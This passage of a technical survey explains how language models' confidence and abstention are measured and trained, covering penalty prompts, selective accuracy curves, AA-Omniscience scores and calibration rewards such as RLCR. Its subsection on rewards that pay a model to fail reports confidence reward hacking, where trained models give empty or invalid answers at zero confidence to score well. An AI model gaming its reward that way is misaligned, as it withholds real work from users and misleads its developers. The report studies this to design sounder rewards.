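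Splitting the task into separate prompts helped the model, which first answered the question, then rated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt made little difference. At low stakes, however, the separate prompts made the models decline some questions on which even a random guess would have scored better on average than declining.

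Newer models had similar trouble. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of them were usually wrong. Their stated confidence hardly changed either. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

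The wording of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement with the *Nature* results. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. He gave twelve small open models Kalai and colleagues' explicit rule to abstain below a given probability. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. When he added an instruction to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and without it, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less often.

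A model can therefore look cautious without responding to the stakes. Moon also tested whether the models struggled because they had to estimate their probability of being right. He showed them one of their own answers, told them how likely it was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The stated threshold still had almost no effect. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the result may not apply to those. Two of the somewhat larger models he tried did respond to the threshold when he supplied the probability, but hardly at all when deciding about their own answers.

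*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most elaborate attempt to get better decisions from a prompt. Its prompt combined a request for the model's confidence, a statement of payoffs, and five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The payoffs were +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", which implies a confidence threshold for answering of 1.4/2, or 70%. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether the answers it had held back were mostly wrong.

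The experiment used PopQA, a question set that includes many questions about obscure people and things. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. Without I-CALM's payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and withheld many answers that it would have got right. Simply inviting the models to say "I don't know" had erratic effects. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and a small Llama model answered almost none.

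I-CALM improves on a plain prompt, but GPT-5 mini was still not following the payoffs. If it had answered only when it was at least 70% likely to be right, no more than about 30% of its answers should have been wrong. Its average score under the stated payoffs rises from about −0.05 with the plain prompt to 0.34 with I-CALM, but abstaining on every question would score 0.40.

The size of the error penalty again mattered very little. When the prompt included the payoffs and the request for confidence but not the five principles, 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left that figure at about 42%. Raising the abstention reward from 0.4 to 40 lowered it to 29%, although at that reward no answer is worth giving, so the model should have abstained every time. Moon's results suggest that whether a prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward.

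Open-rubric questions are still useful for testing whether a model adjusts to the stakes, and a developer whose model did so would score better. But stating the stakes in a prompt is currently an unreliable way to control a model. Applying the threshold from outside often works better. When Zong and colleagues kept only the answers in which GPT-5 mini expressed the most confidence, the error rate was 32%, compared with 36% for I-CALM at the same 56% coverage, though I-CALM did better on the other two models. Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to their models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because they were too often confident in wrong answers.

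## Selective accuracy curves and how to read them

Raising the confidence threshold makes a model answer fewer questions. If its confidence scores tend to be higher for correct answers, it also gets a larger share of those questions right. A selective accuracy curve plots that share against the fraction of questions answered, so a reader can see how much accuracy the model gains by answering fewer questions.

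Selective accuracy curves come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline difficult inputs. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) cites El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) for the practice of weighing errors against the share of cases answered. Its own setup follows Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), who leave the predictor unchanged and use a separate mechanism to select which predictions to release. A confidence threshold filters a language model's answers in the same way.

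### Coverage, selective accuracy and selective risk

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 80 of them and gets 72 right. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, here 80%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, 72 out of 80, or 90%. Selective risk is the share that are wrong, here 10%.

Multiplying coverage by selective accuracy gives raw accuracy, here 72%.

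Fisch and colleagues define selective risk more generally, as the average loss over the answered cases, so a tester could count a wrong drug dose more heavily than a wrong film title. Testers usually count every error as 1, which gives the error rate used here.

### Building a curve from ten answers

Take two models, A and B, that each answer the same ten questions. Sort each model's answers from most to least confident, and write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

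A: 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1

B: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

When the threshold is so high that only each model's most confident answer passes, both models have 100% accuracy because both got that answer right. When the threshold is lowered until a second answer passes, A has one right out of two and B has two out of two. Repeating this down to the last answer gives the whole curve.

| Coverage | A: right so far | A: selective accuracy | B: right so far | B: selective accuracy |
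|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 30% | 2 | 67% | 3 | 100% |
| 40% | 3 | 75% | 4 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 60% | 5 | 100% |
| 60% | 4 | 67% | 5 | 83% |
| 70% | 5 | 71% | 6 | 86% |
| 80% | 5 | 63% | 6 | 75% |
| 90% | 6 | 67% | 6 | 67% |
| 100% | 7 | 70% | 6 | 60% |

At full coverage, selective accuracy equals raw accuracy, and A leads B 70% to 60%. At half coverage, B leads 100% to 60%. The curves meet at 90% coverage, where each model has six right answers out of nine. Plotting selective risk flips the curves vertically and gives the risk-coverage curve, which many papers use instead.

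Raw accuracy sets the right-hand end of the curve, and the ranking of answers by confidence determines the rest. Random confidence scores would give a flat curve, apart from noise. With a perfect ranking, the curve would stay at 100% until all the right answers were included, then fall. B is close to perfect, with only one wrong answer ranked above a right one and an AUROC of 0.96. A's AUROC is 0.43, slightly worse than random, so withholding the less confident half of its answers lowers its accuracy.

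A dip near the left end, like A's drop to 50%, means some of the model's most confident answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues counted errors that post-trained models made with near-certainty, and those errors would show up there.

### Finding the best point for a given penalty

The better model depends on how much a wrong answer matters. For an error penalty *L*, the average score per question is

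coverage × (selective accuracy − *L* × selective risk).

If each model uses the threshold that maximizes its score, A scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than half a point. With a penalty of 1 point, A's best total is 4, from answering everything, and B's is 5. With a penalty of 3 points, A's best total is 1, from giving only its most confident answer, and B's is still 5.

Choosing the highest coverage at which selective accuracy still meets the confidence threshold can give a score no better than abstaining on everything. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. The highest coverage at which B's selective accuracy is still 75% is 80%, with six right answers and two wrong ones, for a score of 6 − 2 × 3 = 0.

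The score is zero because the points gained and lost always cancel when selective accuracy equals the threshold. The threshold rule applies to each answer separately, but selective accuracy is an average, so B's five good answers offset the next three. Only one of those three is right, so B should have stopped after five.

### Summaries of the curve

Papers often compress the curve into one number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, use the standard one, the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC:

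AURC = ∫₀¹ *r*(*c*) d*c*

In this formula, *c* is coverage, not confidence, and *r*(*c*) is the selective risk at that coverage. For ten answers, AURC is the average of the ten selective risks, and lower is better. The table gives AURC and the other common summaries for A and B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AURC | 0.311 | 0.129 |
| Excess AURC | 0.246 | 0.017 |
| Generalised area | 0.18 | 0.11 |
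| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Highest coverage with at least 75% accuracy | 40% | 80% |

AURC depends on both how often a model is right and how well its confidence ranks its answers. On a large test, a model with raw error rate *r* and perfect ranking has an AURC of *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*), which is 0.094 for a model that is right 60% of the time. A model that is right 91% of the time and assigns its confidence at random has an AURC of 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. That ordering may be right for someone choosing a system to use, but it is misleading in a comparison of confidence scores.

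Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the lowest AURC the model could have reached by ranking the same answers perfectly, but the result still depends partly on accuracy. A model with random confidence has an excess AURC of about 0.31 if it is right 60% of the time and about 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, although its ranking carries no information in either case. A lower excess AURC after training may therefore reflect more accurate answers rather than better ranking.

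The generalised area addresses a different problem. AURC gives a great deal of weight to errors near the top of the list. A's wrong second answer counts as half of the answers at 20% coverage, a third at 30%, and so on, and this one error makes up 62% of A's AURC. The generalised version divides the number of wrong answers by all ten questions at every coverage, so the same error makes up half of the total. On a large test, the generalised area equals

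(1 − *a*)²/2 + *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − AUROC),

where *a* is raw accuracy. It still combines answering and ranking, but anyone who knows *a* can separate them again.

Accuracy at a fixed coverage is easier to explain, but it describes only one point on the curve. Either model A or model B can come out ahead, depending on whether coverage is set at 50% or 100%. Coverage at a fixed accuracy is useful for practical decisions, such as how much of its work an office could hand over to a model if 95% of the answers had to be right. However, a small change in the required accuracy can change the coverage sharply. Model A covers every question if the required accuracy is 70%, but only 40% of them if it is 75%.

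### Noise at low coverage

The left-hand end of the curve matters most to people who can't tolerate errors, but it is calculated from the fewest answers. B's perfect accuracy at half coverage comes from five answers. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each question would get all five right about 8% of the time.

Estimates from larger tests also become noisy, but at lower coverage. If a model's true selective accuracy is 90% on a 1,000-question test, the standard error is about one percentage point at full coverage, three points at 10% coverage and more than nine points at 1% coverage. Even after 50 answers without an error, the true error rate could be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 answers without an error.

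Tied confidence scores cause another difficulty. Models that state their confidence tend to use round numbers, so hundreds of answers may share a score of 95%. A threshold must admit all of them or none. If a program breaks ties by the order of the questions in the file, it plots points that no threshold could produce.

### Accepted answers can still be miscalibrated

Like AUROC, a selective accuracy curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a good curve is not evidence that the scores above the threshold are calibrated.

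To show why this matters, Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction that the patient will stay healthy is probably right, so it will usually count in the system's favour on a selective accuracy curve. But a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might choose a very different care plan. A system that answered only the clear cases would also be of little use to radiologists, who need help most with the unclear ones.

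Their alternative, selective calibration, requires calibrated risk estimates only for the patients whom the system accepts. They train a gatekeeper to reject cases where the risk estimate is unreliable, so it can accept a patient whose outcome is uncertain, such as one with a 50% risk, if that estimate is accurate. The system may still give a prediction for a rejected case and withhold only its confidence. Since nobody knows in advance how future cases will differ from past ones, they train the gatekeeper on artificially altered data. In tests on images and lung scans, this method reduced calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by up to about a quarter compared with typical confidence-based selection.

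### A model that abstains by itself gives one point

Drawing a selective accuracy curve requires a confidence score for every answer, including those below the threshold. If a model decides for itself whether to answer or say "I don't know", testing it doesn't show which questions it would answer next if it abstained less often. The test gives only a single point, with one coverage and one selective accuracy.

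OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues provides two such points by breaking down the SimpleQA results of o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, the smaller GPT-5 model from the previous section.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Selective accuracy | 46% | 24% |

OpenAI published the first three rows. The last two are calculated from them, with coverage as right plus wrong and selective accuracy as right divided by coverage. GPT-5-thinking-mini's answers are nearly twice as likely to be right as o4-mini's. Even though GPT-5-thinking-mini declined more than half of the questions, more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

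These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the models answered such different shares of the questions. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

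Common scores for comparing models implicitly assign a value to abstention. Zhang and colleagues point out that raw accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, the share of all questions answered wrongly treats it like a right answer, and accuracy minus that share values it halfway between the two. A model can reduce its error count just by withholding answers at random.

One recommendation is to compare selective risk at matched coverage. If a model trained to abstain answers 73% of the questions, the tester sets a confidence threshold for the other model so that it also answers 73%, then compares their error rates on the questions they answered. Any remaining difference must come from better answers or from better choices about which answers to withhold. A later section separates the two.

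A single point from each model's curve can show which model is better only when one has both higher coverage and higher selective accuracy. That model could withhold answers at random until its coverage matched the other's, and its selective accuracy would stay about the same and still be higher.

The SimpleQA points don't meet this condition, but they still suggest which model is better. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini answers 48 and gets 22 right, while o4-mini answers 99 and gets 24 right. If GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 51 more questions to match o4-mini's coverage, it would need to get only 2 of them right to tie. If o4-mini instead cut its answers to 48, it would have to keep 22 of its 24 right ones to tie, which would take a nearly perfect ranking of its answers by confidence. GPT-5-thinking-mini is therefore probably the better model at either coverage, despite its lower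 raw accuracy.

A tester can sometimes get a second point on the curve by changing how the model decides whether to answer. The consistency check from the previous section, which withholds an answer when two attempts disagree, moved Gemini 3 Pro from about 99% coverage and 72% selective accuracy to about 70% coverage and 87% selective accuracy. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left selective accuracy at about 72%, so the answers the check withheld were more likely to be wrong than the rest.

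### AA-Omniscience and its two scores

The most prominent current test that penalises wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it dropped questions that had become too easy or belonged to the public set, corrected flawed ones and added new ones. It also reports that models score about two points lower on this version on average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions for version 1.1, which models answer in their own words without tools such as web search.

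The main result is an index, now called the net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. It therefore uses an error penalty of 1 and runs from −100 to 100.

The other headline figure, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread because of its name. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions). It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly, not the share of its answers that are wrong. DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but the 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate it reports for Gemini 3 Pro Preview would then add up to far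 more than 100%. Under the actual definition, the model was wrong on 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

The same step converts any result on the test. A model with accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h* answers *h*(1 − *a*) of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The model was therefore wrong on 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Its coverage was 63% and its selective accuracy was 93%. The table adds three other leading models of late 2026, each at its highest listed reasoning setting. Their figures are also calculated from the published scores, so rounding can shift them by about a point.

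| Version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 87% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 93% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 79% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% | 46 |

The conversion slightly understates coverage because it counts partial answers as abstentions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, while the conversion gives 91.0%. Partial answers probably account for the gap.

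Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score and clearly beats Claude Opus 5.5, because it answers more questions and gets a larger share of those right. Its hallucination rate is also higher, at about 57% compared with 50%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. Fable 5.2 has lower numbers for both, but the second is lower by a larger proportion, which raises the rate.

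The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives 21 responses that are not correct, of which about 12 are wrong answers. If it replaced one abstention with a right answer, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12 of 21) to 60% (12 of 20). The company's main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the extra right answer would slightly lower Fable 5.2's overall score.

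A model that knows little can also easily reach a low hallucination rate by rarely answering, and a program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

The net score avoids these problems but doesn't show where on the plot a model lies. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test in September 2026. Argon's coverage was about 58% and its selective accuracy 87%, while Astra's coverage was 82% and its selective accuracy 77%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer instead of 1, Argon would have scored about 28 and Astra about 6.

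A net score can also stay flat when a model's behaviour changes. Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but its wrong answers rose by the same 1.8 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the two increases cancelled and the models scored the same. The effect on the score is the same as if Fable 5 had answered another 3.6% of the questions and got half of them right.

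Adjusting how long a model reasons is no substitute for adjusting a threshold. Fable 5.2's three highest reasoning settings all have a coverage of about 90% and a selective accuracy of 86% or 87%, so they show little more of the curve than a single point would.

Users who can't modify these models can still choose among them by the penalty for a wrong answer. In the table, Fable 5.2 scores highest up to a penalty of about 3, Gemini 4 Carbon between about 3 and 4, and Gemini 4 Argon above that. Applying a threshold to a separate confidence score could change this order. To match Carbon at 63% coverage, Fable 5.2 would have to withhold 28 of its 91 answers per 100 questions, including seven or eight of its twelve errors. Random withholding would catch about four. A confidence score with an AUROC of around 0.75 would probably be enough, and some of the scores compared in the first section did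 better than that. Carbon would have more difficulty matching Fable 5.2, because it would have to answer 28 of the questions it declined and get 21 of them right.

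## Training a model to state a calibrated confidence

A selective accuracy curve depends on the quality of the confidence scores used to build it, and the number a model states when asked is often a poor score. Stated confidence is text, so training can improve it by making some numbers more likely than others. Choosing which number to teach is difficult because nobody knows *q*, the true chance that a particular answer is right.

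In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans estimated *q* by measuring how often GPT-3 got arithmetic questions of a given type right, then used supervised fine-tuning to make it state that figure as its confidence. Most questions people ask do not sort into types as neatly as arithmetic questions do. The targets also go out of date if further training makes the model more accurate. Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule avoids both problems because it only needs each answer to be marked right or wrong.

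### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a developer can use its negative, −(*c* − *v*)², as a reward, where *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model outputs 90% confidence on answers that are right half the time, its average reward is −0.41. An output of 50% would raise that to −0.25, so training gradually moves the stated confidence toward 50%.

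Used alone, this reward can seriously harm accuracy. An honest model's expected reward is −*q*(1 − *q*), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and an answer that is certain to be wrong is much easier to produce. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the Brier reward to a model already trained for accuracy. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

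Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a right answer:

reward = *v* − (*c* − *v*)².

A right answer therefore earns 2*c* − *c*² and a wrong one −*c*². At 80% confidence, these are 0.96 and −0.64. The expected reward is

*q*(2*c* − *c*²) − (1 − *q*)*c*² = 2*cq* − *c*² = *q*² − (*c* − *q*)².

This proves both parts of the paper's theorem. Stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when *c* = *q*, so stating an honest confidence gives the highest expected reward. That reward is *q*², so it is always higher for an answer that is more likely to be correct.

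RLCR gives a model less reason to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong than ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correctness. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.05 under RLVR. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925 under RLCR.

Some other proper scoring rules, such as the log score, don't work in place of the Brier score. For a stated confidence *c*, the log score gives ln *c* if the answer is right and ln(1 − *c*) if it is wrong. If a right answer also earns one point, an honest model with probability *q* of being right has an expected reward of *q* + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

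| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

When the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the log score (using the natural log) of the stated confidence, an answer certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets a higher reward than an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right gets on average. The honest attempt gets a higher average reward only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

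To prevent this, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least as large as the greatest extra penalty the scoring rule can give a right answer over a wrong one at the same confidence, *c*. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − *c*)² − *c*² = 1 − 2*c*, which never exceeds 1, so RLCR's one-point bonus is just enough. If a developer doubled the Brier term to emphasise calibration, the expected reward for honestly reporting a confidence of *q* would become 2*q*² − *q*, which is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct. For the log score, the extra penalty is ln((1 − *c*)/*c*), which grows without limit as *c* approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every confidence level.

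### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both necessary paragraphs in a third of the examples, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, so the model often had to guess. It wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its doubts, and then its confidence in the answer.

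They trained a second copy with RLVR and asked for its confidence only at test time. They also tried two other sources of confidence scores for that model's answers, the average probability of the answer's tokens and a separate classifier. The classifier was another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to predict whether an answer was right. The table gives results for 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present, and averages for six tests on other material.

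| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR was 0.9 percentage points less accurate than RLVR, which is well within the margin of error of about three points either way. Calibration improved greatly, but the RLVR model was a very weak baseline for it. That model stated close to 100% confidence on nearly everything, so its calibration error equaled its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tests.

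A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. RLVR's Brier score was 0.37 and RLCR's was 0.21, so a model could get most of this improvement by always stating its average accuracy. But RLCR did more than memorise one figure. It was right only 44% of the time on held-out questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as in training, yet its confidence also suited the easier test, where it was right 62% of the time.

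RLCR's ranking results are less impressive. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence ranked answers only about as well as the RLVR model's token probabilities, which the model already produces when it answers. Those probabilities were poorly calibrated, but a developer could remap them using some answers marked right or wrong. On the other tests, RLCR ranked answers better than both the token probabilities and the classifier.

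The calibration error averaged 0.21 on those tests but varied widely between them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it was 0.06. On SimpleQA, RLCR was right 12% of the time and its error was 0.34, so its confidence was far too high. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it was right 91% of the time and its error was 0.30, so its confidence was far too low. The RLVR model had a lower error there, 0.09, because claiming near-certainty happens to suit a test on which almost every answer is right.

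Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model for this analysis lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip it raised its calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut the length of its responses by more than half. A developer who pays per token might accept that trade.

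After training on 15,000 maths problems, RLCR and separate classifiers had the same calibration error on maths tests, 0.10, but the classifiers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Damani and colleagues raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 by first fine-tuning the model on 500 solutions with critiques by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt brought accuracy back to about 50%.

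### Rewards that pay a model to fail

The log score can make an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 the most rewarding choice, but training doesn't always lead a model to make it. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which it did. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the log score it nearly always gave the invalid answer, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration perfect. With RLCR it was right 34% of the time. When they used the log score on HotpotQA, however, the model still attempted the questions, and its accuracy was 59.5%.

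Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the problem, which they call confidence reward hacking, on ordinary questions too. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training with five rewards on a similarly altered HotpotQA. Easy questions had both necessary paragraphs, medium ones had one and hard ones had neither.

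| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, the faulty rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions. On a set of difficult maths problems, the doubled Brier term and the log score both reduced accuracy to zero. On an easier maths set and on unaltered HotpotQA, neither reduced it by more than about six percentage points. Difficulty can't fully explain the damage, because Damani and colleagues trained a larger model with the log score on a similar mix of missing paragraphs, and its accuracy didn't collapse.

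A developer can make the log score safe by weakening it. Tan and colleagues cut its weight to about 0.19 and set a floor of about 0.5% on the confidence used in the reward. Accuracy then matched that of a model trained for correctness alone.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) also limits how extreme the log score can become, but has no separate reward for correctness. The danger of deliberate failure is smaller if the calibration reward applies only to the part of the response that discusses and states confidence, because the model gets no reward for changing its answer. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this idea with the Brier score, starting from their RLVR model. Accuracy stayed at 62% and calibration error was only 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, the same as if the model had always stated 62% confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* uses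 the log score, so this result doesn't test it directly.

### One reward for every threshold

RLCR's reward adds a calibration term to a correctness term. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward by starting from the decision whether to answer. They first tried putting a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt during training, but this failed, as the next section explains. They then had the model state a confidence *c* and applied the threshold outside the model, releasing the answer only if *c* was at least *t*.

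A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. Answering has an expected score of 2*q* − 1, so it beats abstaining when *q* > *t*, as the threshold rule requires. Now average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, each equally likely. When *t* is below *c*, the system gives the answer and scores 2*v* − 1. When *t* is above *c*, it abstains and scores 2*t* − 1. The average is

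*c*(2*v* − 1) + ∫ₜ₌𝑐¹ (2*t* − 1) d*t* = 2*cv* − *c* + *c* − *c*² = 2*cv* − *c*².

This is 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which equals the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Half of those thresholds correspond to an error penalty below 1, and only a tenth to a penalty above 9. A developer of a medical system would probably want more weight on the high penalties.

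Weighting the thresholds differently gives other rewards. Wu and colleagues put most of the weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%, which produces a limited version of the log score. Tan and colleagues considered all rewards that depend only on correctness and stated confidence, and that never give the model a reason to misstate its confidence or choose a worse answer. They proved that every such reward is a weighted average over thresholds, with or without a fixed bonus for a correct answer.

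The scale of the scores also matters. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*), as is more familiar, the average score is *c* when the answer is right and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. A wrong answer at 99% confidence then loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. A model still gets the highest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, but overstating that chance lowers the expected score more than understating it by the same amount.

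Tan and colleagues found that such differences usually affect the trained model in the expected direction. After training for correctness alone, the average confidence of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, was 59 percentage points above its accuracy. A reward that was lenient towards overconfidence reduced the gap to 39 points, and the reward that heavily penalised confident errors reduced it to 2. RLCR, which penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, did not fit the expected order, as it left the model 6 points underconfident.

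### A 4-billion-parameter model and GPT-5

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME, an American maths competition. They also asked larger commercial models to state their confidence on the same problems. They measured calibration error as smooth expected calibration error (smooth ECE).

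| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, rewarded for correctness | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 4B, RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The small model was much better than GPT-5 at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, though slightly worse calibrated. It had the advantage of training on similar problems with a reward for its stated confidence, while GPT-5 had only a prompt. Even without that reward, the small model ranked its answers better than GPT-5 did.

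The paper's main measure is the improvement in the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. The small model's ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2, from 0.65 to about 1.5. GPT-5's rose by a factor of about 1.2, from 2.1 to about 2.6, so GPT-5 was still the better choice for someone who needed correct answers.

The researchers then tested the small model on SimpleQA's factual questions without further training. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 before any of their training, so some of what it had learned from mathematics carried over. Calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The paper's abstract describes this as on par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only Gemini's error was similar, at 0.45. Grok's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10. The small model got only 6% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 means its stated confidence averaged roughly 50%. Wu and colleagues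 conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. The higher AUROC gives this some support, but a user who took the model's stated confidence literally would be badly misled.

### Using the critic, and flagging single steps

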